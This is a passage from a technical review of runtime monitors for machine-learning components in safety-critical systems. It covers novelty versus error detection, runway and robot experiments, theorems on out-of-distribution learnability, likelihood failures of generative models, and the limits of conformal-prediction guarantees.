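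Guérin and colleagues say developers can build the monitor the same way whether it is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs, changing only how they evaluate it and which training examples they treat as normal. When the team left misclassified training images out of the boxes, as Henzinger and colleagues had done, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 percent, with hardly any loss of precision.

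### Classifiers that don't notice new classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that monitors based on a classifier's activations or probabilities are often bad at detecting novelty. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns what distinguishes the two. Its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane, so an aeroplane may produce ordinary activations and a confident answer.

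In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. A monitor that measured how far the activations were from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A better distance measure might help, so they also estimated the best possible result by training a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images. This gives the classifier information that no real monitor has, but it still couldn't separate the two groups completely on difficult data. Its AUROC stayed more than 0.05 below a perfect score even with the largest network they tried, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data.

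Monitors based on class probabilities did no better. Li and colleagues tested them on 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the monitors also accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

When a monitor misses an image from a new class, it also misses a failure by the network, so these results should worry anyone who wants to detect errors. Some of Li and colleagues' other evidence is less damaging for error detection. Networks were often uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, and the monitors were poor at distinguishing these from unfamiliar photographs (AUROC about 0.6). Li and colleagues count an alarm on such a photograph as a mistake because the photograph is familiar, but Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success if the network picked the wrong object.

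Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can make it misclassify some that it would otherwise have got right. Li and colleagues tested *outlier exposure*, which adds unfamiliar images to the training and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes for them. Detection of new classes improved on most test sets, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to decide whether a component should cope with a change or report it. They think coping is often the better goal for noisy images or images from another hospital.

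### A runway detector and a robot arm

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on a safety-related component in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained an object detector to find the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The detector made an error on 20.2 percent of these images, by a strict standard that required the predicted box to closely match the true one.

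Their novelty monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Their error monitor uses activation boxes built only from correct detections. They tested the monitors on the original images and on versions with added fog, noise and other defects.

The table gives the share of errors that each monitor caught, followed by the share of all images that it rejected, both calculated from the published results. If a monitor rejected images at random, the two shares would be equal on average.

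| Images | Detector wrong | Novelty monitor: errors caught / images rejected | Error monitor: errors caught / images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 11% |
| Slightly too bright | 28% | 85% / 81% | 23% / 15% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 40% | 21% / 13% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 95% | 27% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 13% |

Within each row, the novelty monitor is about as good as chance at picking out the wrong outputs. It catches every error in heavy noise because it rejects every image. Its alarms do help show whether the conditions as a whole are bad, since it rejects about a fifth of the original images and all of the noisy ones, on which the detector is wrong four times as often.

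The error monitor is more useful on the original images, where 38 percent of those it rejects are errors. In heavy noise, the images it rejects are less likely to be errors than the ones it accepts. Dario and colleagues point out that the same disturbances affect both the detector and a monitor tied to it. Missed runways may also contribute, since the monitor checks only the boxes that the detector draws.

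Dario and colleagues also checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the specified domain. The component was wrong on 22 percent of the images this check rejected, hardly more than its error rate on the whole test. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors on the original images, but they rejected 41 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues don't consider this good enough for a safety-critical system. A more sophisticated novelty monitor, such as an autoencoder, might do better than one based on four simple image properties.

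Results for robot policies are similar. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on ten simulated tasks after changing the camera, the lighting, the wording of the instruction or something else. The policy succeeded in 751 runs and failed in 649. A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in all 1,400 runs, so if its alarms were treated as predictions of failure, more than half would be wrong.

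They therefore use two stages. The first checks the starting image and instruction for a change, with an AUROC of 0.945. The second estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and internal activations, and reaches an AUROC of 0.850 after 60 actions. The second stage runs only if the first finds a change, so the system cannot warn of failures that follow a familiar start. The researchers state that a familiar start is not a prediction of success.

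*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced the FIPER monitor, sorts robot runs into the same four cases. Its criterion for a good score is that failed runs in familiar conditions score higher than successful runs in unfamiliar ones. A score that measured only novelty would reverse that order.

### Why unfamiliar conditions may matter anyway

Safety engineers can reply that test results are evidence only about conditions like the ones tested, so leaving those conditions matters even if the output is right. Suppose a sign detector passed 10,000 independent tests in daylight without an error. Its error rate in daylight is below 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it has also read 50 out of 50 signs correctly at night, its error rate at night could still be as high as 6 percent. A monitor that reports darkness is therefore useful even though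 all 50 outputs at night were correct.

This is a good reason to keep novelty monitors, but it means their alarms indicate missing evidence rather than a probable error, which is another reason for a mild first response. Novelty monitors also don't address errors on familiar inputs.

Another reply is that developers can't build an error detector without recorded errors, and good components make few errors. If a component is wrong once in 10,000 images, developers need about a million labelled images to collect 100 errors. Recorded accidents are even rarer. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note that reliability requirements make failures of the whole system extremely rare, even when its learned parts often make errors.

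The scarcity of errors is a smaller obstacle to building monitors than it seems. None of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared learned from recorded errors. The researchers needed errors only to evaluate the monitors. If a component was trained on labelled data, developers can find its errors by running it on labelled test images. The failure predictor of Zhu and colleagues learned from failures, which a simulator can produce easily. But errors from a test set or a simulator come only from the conditions that the developers chose to include, so a monitor tuned on them may do badly in other conditions. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including unfamiliar images when testing error detectors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also calls for testing on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, because the usual measures still score them separately.

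In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), a robot did better with both novelty detection and failure detection than with either alone. The novelty detector flagged unfamiliar states that might lead to failure later, and the failure detector detected small but critical changes in familiar states.

### Judging an input by its consequences

Sinha and colleagues distinguish a shift in the distribution of the data from *functional uncertainty*, which concerns when a particular model can be trusted. A model may be unreliable on a rare input even if the distribution hasn't changed. The standard for reliability also depends on how the rest of the system uses the output. For a delivery drone, engineers could measure a vision model's errors by their effect on the landing instead of by the usual accuracy score.

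Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown breed. This miss is unlikely to cause a collision, but missing a nearby tree might. A novelty monitor would react to the bird, and a pure error monitor would treat both misses alike. Sinha and colleagues want a "goal-oriented" measure of uncertainty that responds to the tree but not to the bird.

In the emergency braking example, the fallback has to take over about 65 metres from the obstacle when the car is travelling at 27 metres per second. A camera estimate of 95 metres when the true distance is 100 doesn't affect the decision, but an estimate of 70 metres when the true distance is 64 makes the car brake too late. These errors are almost equal in size, so the monitor needs the car's speed and the braking rule to tell them apart. Cai and Koutsoukos's saliency maps account only for the distance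 estimate, not how the brakes use it, whereas Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts violations of the safety rule directly.

Sinha and colleagues present a research agenda without an algorithm or experiment to support it. They acknowledge that the methods available at the time were often heuristic, not aimed at the system's goal, or impossible to verify after conditions changed. Engineers would also have to update a goal-oriented monitor whenever they changed the planner or the brakes, so it would lose the independence that makes a simple novelty monitor attractive.

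### Observations that would settle the question

For a given system, developers can largely settle the dispute by filling in the table of four cases with real data. They need to record a random sample of inputs from operation, including those that raised no alarm, and then check whether each output was right. For a distance estimator, they could check the outputs against a more accurate sensor on a few test vehicles. If they examined only the alarms, they would never see the familiar inputs with wrong outputs.

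Even a perfect novelty detector can be the main safeguard only if most errors occur on unfamiliar inputs and the system can tolerate its false alarms. Developers should also compare error rates with and without an alarm under the same conditions, which the runway data make possible. If the rates are equal, an alarm may be a reason to leave those conditions, but it isn't a reason to reject one output and accept the next.

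Developers should then repeat the count with only the errors that would have changed what the system did. For example, 36 of the 105 painted-line attacks that Cai and Koutsoukos's method flagged caused no crash, and whether those alarms were false depends on which count the developers use. If the two counts lead to different conclusions, the second matters more for safety.

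## Whether a monitor can recognise what nobody anticipated

Developers can count errors only on inputs they have recorded, so the count leaves out situations that have never occurred and that nobody thought to test. Engineers want assurance monitors largely for such situations. Traditional safety assurance doesn't help much with them because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, it needs most of the safety knowledge in advance. Even the list of intended conditions is often incomplete. According to Cheng and colleagues, developers often define the operational design domain only implicitly, through the data they collect. A monitor then has to find the edge of the domain from examples that all lie inside it.

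The emergency brake's monitors detected heavy rain, though they had never trained on it. But Cai and Koutsoukos had chosen heavy rain for the test, so the result doesn't show that the monitors would detect a change nobody anticipated. Theorists have proved that no monitor can detect every possible change.

### The overlap problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, treat detection as a learning problem. Familiar inputs come from one distribution and unfamiliar inputs from another, and a share α of the inputs in operation is unfamiliar. The monitor trains only on familiar inputs. Its *risk* is the probability that it misjudges an input:

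risk = (1 − α) × P(alarm | familiar) + α × P(no alarm | unfamiliar)

Detection is *learnable* for a given collection of distribution pairs if some training method approaches the lowest possible risk on every pair as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues prove that no method can do this if the collection contains every possible pair.

The difficulty is easiest to see when the two distributions overlap. Suppose 10 percent of a car's training images show light fog. In some new situation, half the images show fog that looks exactly the same. Even if the monitor judges all other images correctly, it must either accept or reject the foggy ones. The table shows its errors in 10,000 images:

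| Share of unfamiliar images | Errors if it accepts fog | Errors if it rejects fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 990 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 500 |

The monitor should accept fog in the first case and reject it in the second. But the training images are the same in both cases, so they contain no information about which choice is right, and adding more wouldn't help.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, proves that the problem remains under AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose fog and snow each appear in 10 percent of the training images, and that one new situation contains only fog and another only snow. A monitor that ranks fog as strangest and snow second has an AUROC of 0.95 in the fog situation but 0.85 in the snow situation. If it ranks them equally, it gets 0.90 in both. No ranking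 gets 0.95 in both, although 0.95 is achievable in either one alone.

### What developers have to assume

Detection can still be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves this with very simple rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all unfamiliar inputs equal the excluded number, a finite training set isn't enough to identify it. The result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that rules this simple would make detection possible when one of them is perfect.

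Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no training method can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions that don't overlap, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If α is 0.1, any monitor misjudges at least 9 percent of inputs in its worst case, compared with 10 percent for a monitor that never raises an alarm.

Detection becomes possible if developers can assume more about the data. The simplest assumption is that every unfamiliar input is further than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A monitor can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri compare several assumptions:

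| Assumption | Is detection learnable? | Can developers know in advance how much data is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Distance of more than τ | Yes | Only if the familiar data lie within a known range |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Only if the familiar data lie within a known range |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No | No |
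| No overlap, a convex region, and familiar data with a density | Yes | No |

A smooth density keeps most unfamiliar inputs from lying very close to the familiar ones, or the other way round. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity alone doesn't help in two or more dimensions, because nearly all the familiar inputs may lie exactly on the region's edge, like points on the rim of a disc, and any finite number of examples leaves gaps along the rim.

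Even where detection is learnable, it may take far too much data. If each input had ten numbers and developers divided the range of each number into ten steps, they would have ten billion combinations to cover. An image has thousands of numbers. Fang and colleagues also prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap can be learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels.

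These theorems concern the worst case, and real roads are not designed to defeat a monitor. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. That is plausible, but a monitor's success then depends on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. The assumption of a minimum distance is reasonable only if unfamiliar inputs are far from familiar ones by the measure the monitor computes. An input that looks very different to a person may be close by that measure.

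### Higher likelihood for foreign images

The best-known example comes from *generative models*, which learn the probability density of their training images. An obvious monitor raises an alarm when the model gives a new image a low density, or *likelihood*. Researchers had proposed this by 1994, and many considered such models robust against unfamiliar inputs.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a generative model that calculates the density exactly. They trained it on one set of images and tested it on another. The table shows the results in bits for each number in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

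| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. The difference is about one bit per value, but a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so the density of a typical house-number image was about 2^3300 times that of a typical familiar photograph. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value, so a monitor based on this likelihood would probably accept the picture from a covered camera lens.

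Two other kinds of generative model, including a variational autoencoder, had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models hardly changed the result. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two sets of images have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less. They lie near the middle of the range that the photographs cover, where the density is high. For a simplified version of Glow, the average log-likelihood of the house numbers exceeds that of the photographs by approximately

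(1/2σ²) × (12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance between the two sets in the three colour channels. The values of a depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell curve from which the model generates images. Since squares are never negative, no choice of weights reverses the effect. The formula is a rough approximation, but it correctly predicted that greying an image, which moves its pixels towards the middle value, would raise its likelihood. Fog also reduces contrast, so such a monitor could score a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one.

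### Attempts to repair the likelihood

These models also never generate house numbers, which seems odd if house numbers are so likely. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by distinguishing density from probability, which is density times volume. In their example, the familiar data lie on a thin sheet and the foreign data along a thin thread. Suppose the sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, and the thread has 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If the model gives the thread only a thousandth of the total probability, the density at the thread's centre is still ten times that at the sheet's centre.

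Their monitor therefore also estimates the *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which a given image can vary, according to the model. This dimension is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. The monitor accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high enough. Kamkari and colleagues report that this matches or beats the best methods that use the same generative models.

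Earlier repairs corrected the likelihood in other ways. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images tend to get a high likelihood, so it introduced a score that adjusts for complexity. The score worked well on 12 data sets. However, *Resultant* (2024) points out that complexity can't explain failures when familiar and unfamiliar images are about equally complex, and it calls the problem unresolved.

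*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) treats unusually high likelihoods as suspicious, as well as unusually low ones. This fails if images unlike the training data have ordinary likelihoods. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR photographs had an average likelihood closer to the expected value than new faces did, so no threshold could have rejected the photographs and accepted the faces.

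A newer method, in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), uses a model that turns familiar images into random noise with a known distribution, then tests whether the noise from a single new image fits that distribution. The method assumes that an unfamiliar image produces unusual noise. But another method the paper describes relies on diffusion models turning even unfamiliar images into approximately ordinary noise, so the assumption may not hold for every model.

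Better generative models don't necessarily make better monitors. Li and colleagues found the likelihood failure even in a modern diffusion model. They also fitted a simple density model to an image classifier's activations and deliberately made the fit worse. The likelihood of familiar test images fell, but detection of unfamiliar ones steadily improved.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible score when unfamiliar data are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. Images of house numbers and foggy roads aren't spread this way. A uniformly random image looks like television static, which a working camera is very unlikely to record.

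### How researchers choose the unfamiliar data

Researchers usually test a detector by training it on one data set and choosing another to represent unfamiliar input. The result shows how well the detector handles the kinds of novelty they thought of. Researchers found the likelihood failure only when they tried certain pairs of data sets, and a monitor that passes today's tests may fail on a pair nobody has tried yet.

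This makes misses harder to measure than false alarms. Developers can estimate the false alarm rate by collecting more familiar images, but they can't estimate the miss rate for unforeseen situations this way because they can't sample those situations at random.

Researchers' choices can also affect the detector itself, because they may use known outliers to tune or train it. Good results with known outliers are therefore weak evidence of how well it will detect unknown ones. Nalisnick and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which generative models beat a simple nearest-neighbour method only when researchers could use known outliers to choose the settings. Cai and Koutsoukos likewise tuned their thresholds on runs with heavy rain. Fang and colleagues say that detectors trained on some unfamiliar data do much better than those that aren't, but they call it a strong assumption that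 such data will be available.

A fairer test would keep the unfamiliar data secret from the developers. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a learned component before deployment. The same testers could choose unfamiliar conditions after the developers have fixed the monitor and its threshold. Someone would still have anticipated these conditions, but the developers couldn't have tuned the monitor to them. Deliberate deception needs separate tests, because an attacker can design inputs that the monitor classifies as familiar but that still mislead the component.

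### Near and far novelty

Benchmarks test far and near novelty separately. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, handwritten digits are far and the photographs in CIFAR-100 are near. The division isn't always obvious. Fang and colleagues list clothing as near novelty for a network trained on digits, presumably because both sets contain small grey images in a similar style.

Near novelty is harder to detect than far novelty. In the 2026 benchmark by Yahiaoui and colleagues, the weighted activation boxes' far score exceeded their near score by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 16 on ImageNet-1K. The far scores were almost the same, so a developer who saw only those would think the monitor worked equally well on both datasets. On ImageNet-1K, the monitor ranked a random near image as less strange than a random familiar one about a fifth of the time.

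*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a fundamental trade-off between detecting near and far out-of-distribution inputs, citing earlier studies which suggest that no single method excels at both. The benchmark partly fits this description, since the boxes did well on far images by themselves but needed the softmax probabilities to do well on near ones.

A possible theoretical explanation for the difference is that far images meet the assumption of a minimum distance, while near images overlap with the training data. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when near novelty can be detected. This question matters for vehicles because many new situations combine familiar things. For example, a trailer carrying a traffic light consists of two familiar objects, so an image of it may resemble many training images.

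### When the monitor and the component miss the same thing

Even an imperfect monitor is useful if it fails on different inputs than the component does. Suppose a component is wrong on 1 percent of inputs and its monitor misses 10 percent of those errors. One input in 1,000 then leads to an unnoticed failure. If the monitor misses half of the errors because it shares the component's weakness, the rate is one in 200. Estimating this rate therefore requires the monitor's miss rate on the component's own errors, not on a separate set of strange images.

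A monitor trained on the same data as the component doesn't always share its weaknesses. If the data contain no murky water, the component may fail there, but a novelty monitor may raise an alarm because the data lack it. Shared data are more harmful when they contain a mistake. If every training image has the same smear on the lens, the monitor learns to treat the smear as normal. A monitor also shares a weakness if its measure of similarity is too coarse, as when the autoencoder for the emergency brake often missed distances absent from the training data.

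Monitors that read the learned component's activations depend even more on that component. Cheng and colleagues describe one that records which neurons in a layer are on or off for each training image. It raises an alarm if the pattern for a new image differs from every recorded pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons. If the network produces the same pattern for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one, the monitor raises no alarm. Allowing more differences reduces false alarms but makes the monitor more likely to miss unfamiliar objects.

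The runway test by Dario and colleagues shows how strongly alarms and errors can depend on each other. In heavy noise, the error monitor caught only 6 percent of the detector's errors, but the published results imply that it raised alarms on roughly 45 percent of the correct outputs. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.4 between errors and alarms, compared with about 0.15 on the original images. A measurement in good conditions would therefore not have revealed this negative correlation.

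Some checks don't rely on the component's training data. Cheng and colleagues list checks based on redundancy, consistency over time, and knowledge such as Newton's laws. If a detector places a pedestrian 10 metres further along the road after a tenth of a second, she would have to be moving at 100 metres per second. Software can reject this result without having seen the cause of the error before. But a detector that misses the same pedestrian in every image would still pass a consistency check, and comparing sensors can't reveal an error they all share.

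### Large pretrained models as monitors

Large models are trained on text and images from the internet, which may cover situations that a robot's developers never considered. A car's training data may contain no trailer carrying a traffic light, but a language model has probably learned that trailers transport things and that a traffic light being transported doesn't control the road. A monitor could use the language model to check whether a scene makes sense, not just whether it resembles the car's training data.

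In 2024, Sinha and colleagues developed this idea for robots in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A fast first stage uses a language model to turn an observation into a list of numbers, then compares that list with those from familiar experience. If the observation looks unusual, a slower model reasons about it and chooses a fallback. Meanwhile, the robot follows a plan that keeps the possible fallbacks available. The fast stage detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned in words, even when it used a fairly small language model. Sentinel, which Agia describes, also leaves the slower problems to its vision-language model.

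Speed remains a limitation. In the 2026 tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the vision-language model Robometer needed about half a second for each judgement, during which a car on a motorway travels about 15 metres. Robometer achieved its good detection rate after fine-tuning on the same tasks, including failed runs. The result shows that a large model can learn to recognise known failures, but not whether it would recognise an unforeseen one.

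Pretraining also makes such tests harder to design. Developers often can't inspect all of the model's training data, which may include a public benchmark. Images that are new to the component may therefore have been in the monitor's training data. This helps in operation, but a high test score then doesn't show how the monitor would handle inputs that are new to both. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that images familiar to the component are easy to separate from unfamiliar ones, either, as Li and colleagues found with their largest network.

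General knowledge also helps little with errors peculiar to one component. If a detector never learned to read a common sign, that sign still looks ordinary to another model. A large model could find the error by reading the sign too and comparing its result with the detector's. But it would then be a second detector, and developers would need to measure how often the two make the same mistake.

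## What the statistical guarantees promise in operation

Conformal prediction comes with mathematical proofs about familiar data, and papers on monitors often rely on them. Cai and Koutsoukos, for example, describe their rain monitor as having a "well-calibrated false alarm rate". Developers can't measure how often a monitor misses situations that nobody anticipated, so a proof about those misses would be especially valuable, but the proofs for conformal prediction don't cover them.

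### What conformal methods limit

If a new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its p-value satisfies, for every threshold t,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar images but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects unfamiliar ones. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when p ≤ 0.01 but gives every image a random score. It raises false alarms on 1 percent of familiar images, as guaranteed, but also detects only 1 percent of unfamiliar images. A monitor based on a generative model's likelihood could detect even fewer, because it may score unfamiliar images as more ordinary than familiar ones.

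The limit on how often a prediction set omits the true label is also guaranteed only for exchangeable data, so on unfamiliar inputs the set could contain a single wrong label every time. No theorem guarantees that such inputs will produce an empty set, which Boursinos and Koutsoukos suggest as a warning sign.

The limit also covers all inputs together, not just those the monitor accepts. For the wall-following robot at ε = 0.01, the set contained several labels for 45.8 percent of inputs, and the monitor would reject those. If every error fell among the remaining 54.2 percent, the error rate of the accepted outputs could reach 0.01/0.542, or 1.8 percent, without breaking the guarantee. (In the test it was at most 0.4 percent.)

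Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets developers could have collected, while each team has only one. The monitors for the painted-line attacks had 127 calibration images. An alarm for any image stranger than all 127 has an average false alarm rate of 1/128, or 0.8 percent, but a team's actual rate depends on how strange its strangest calibration image is. Even with independent images, one team in twenty would have a rate above 2.3 percent. With the 2,040 calibration images of the rain test and a threshold of 0.01, the rate would usually lie between 0.6 and 1.5 percent. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95 percent, but tests that use them sometimes detect fewer outliers.

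### Ten p-values from similar images

The rain monitor bases each alarm on several p-values. One version combines those of the last ten images in a martingale M and raises an alarm when log M exceeds 14. If the ten p-values were independent and evenly spread, and the logarithm is natural, the probability of this would be at most e⁻¹⁴, less than one in a million. At 20 images a second, that allows about one false alarm every 17 hours.

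But images taken a twentieth of a second apart look almost the same. In the extreme case, all ten have the same p-value, and log M exceeds 14 whenever that value is below about 0.02. This happens for 2 percent of familiar images, so the probability of an alarm is more than 20,000 times the upper bound for independent p-values. Real video lies between the extremes of independent and identical p-values.

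Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive images are correlated. They assume that a short window is still exchangeable if the camera is fast compared with changes in the scene, so that successive images differ mainly by random noise. But exchangeability isn't enough, because ten copies of one image are also exchangeable, since reordering them changes nothing, and they provide no more evidence than one copy. The autoencoder's ten reconstructions of a single image have the same problem. If the image is rare but familiar, all ten will probably look strange.

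P-values are also correlated when they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between any two is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. This hardly matters for ten images, but it does for a long recording. They analyse Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms. With three times as many test examples as calibration examples, a test designed for a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5 percent. An hour of video contains 72,000 images, about 35 times as many as the rain test's calibration set, and their formula gives a rate of 39 percent even if the images are otherwise independent. A monitor therefore can't simply keep combining p-values over a long drive.

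The proven limit on the false alarm rate applies to alarms on single images, not to the combined alarm. The combined alarm's low rate comes only from measurements over 108 runs.

### A p-value of zero

Under Cai and Koutsoukos' definition, an image stranger than every calibration image has a p-value of zero, so a single such image makes the martingale infinite and triggers the alarm. Among 2,041 exchangeable images, the new one has a 1/2,041 chance of being the strangest. At 20 images a second, this would happen about 35 times an hour.

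The repair is to count the new image as well:

p = (1 + number of calibration images with αᵢ ≥ α) / (n + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is now 1/2,041, or about 0.0005. If one of the last ten images has this p-value and the others have 0.5, M is about 0.85, far below the alarm threshold. Five of the ten must have the minimum p-value before log M exceeds 14. If the earlier images were ordinary, the repaired monitor therefore takes a quarter of a second to react to even the strangest new images.

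### Alarms per hour and misses per run

At 20 images a second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent per image produces 720 false alarms an hour. To get only one false alarm in 100 hours while judging each image separately, developers would need a threshold of one in 7.2 million. With n calibration images, the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so they would also need about 7.2 million calibration images. In practice they have to combine evidence from several images and account for the dependence between them.

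Measured false-alarm rates are also uncertain when the test is short. If the 108 familiar runs in the rain test lasted about seven seconds each, like the example in the paper, they total less than 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour at 95 percent confidence.

The monitors missed none of the 92 runs with heavy rain. If the true miss rate is q, the probability of such a result is

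(1 − q)⁹²

The result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 runs without a miss. Even then, the figure would apply only to rain that sets in as it did in the simulator, and not to fog or an unfamiliar vehicle.

### When unfamiliar situations are rare

In the rain test, 46 percent of the runs became unfamiliar. On real roads the share is probably much smaller, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose a monitor catches 97 percent of unfamiliar trips and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of familiar ones. The table shows its alarms in 100,000 trips:

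| Unfamiliar trips | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46,000 (as in the test) | 44,620 | 540 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 970 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 | 97 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The monitor performs equally well in every row. In the last row, 99 out of 100 alarms are false, so an operator who checked every alarm would probably stop checking.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps this rate below a chosen limit when it uses conformal p-values for independent examples. The procedure sorts a whole batch of p-values and applies a stricter threshold when few of them are small. It cannot flag anything until the batch is complete, so it suits engineers reviewing recordings after a trip better than a car that has to brake.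 If the batch is an hour of video, the limit is 10 percent and there are 2,040 calibration images, the procedure flags nothing unless at least 353 images, or about 18 seconds of video, have very low p-values.

### An average that hides a dangerous minute

Adaptive methods, such as Lin and colleagues' safety monitor, do not assume exchangeability, but their guarantees hold only on average over the long run. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this kind of guarantee as generally the best one can hope for with arbitrary data.

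A hypothetical example shows how little the average may mean for a single drive. Suppose the monitor uses a target error rate of 10 percent and a step size of 0.005, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, and checks four times a second. For seven and a half minutes the road is empty and every forecast is exactly right, so the margin is zero. The car then enters heavy traffic, and every forecast overestimates the distance to the nearest vehicle by 5 metres.

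| Stretch of road | Checks | Errors | Working level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 7.5 minutes | 1,800 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Heavy traffic, 50 seconds | 200 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Whole drive | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 0.1 |

The quiet stretch raised the working level to 1, so at first the margin doesn't have to cover any of the stored errors. Each failure increases the share it must cover, but most of the stored errors are zeros from the empty road, so the margin doesn't reach 5 metres until the 201st check in traffic. Before then, the monitor raises no alarm if the car comes up to 5 metres closer to another vehicle than the rule allows. The average failure rate is exactly on target, although every failure happened in the one dangerous minute.

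This is close to the worst case. Real forecasts vary, and occasional small errors on the empty road would have kept the level near 0.1. With these settings, the bounds that Gibbs and Candès prove for the level also limit an unbroken series of errors to roughly 220, which would last about 11 seconds in a monitor that made 20 checks a second.

The safety theorem of Lin and colleagues is also about an average. Let δ be the target error rate and γ the step size. If the monitor raises no alarm during T checks, the average probability that the car keeps the rule is at least

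1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ)

With their settings and 200 checks, this is 79.5 percent. Over a very long drive it approaches 90 percent, which is still far too low for a rule about collisions.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) emphasises that a useless monitor can also satisfy the average guarantee. For example, a monitor could use an infinite margin at nine of every ten checks and a margin that always fails at the tenth. Its error rate would be exactly 10 percent, although it would use no information about the road.

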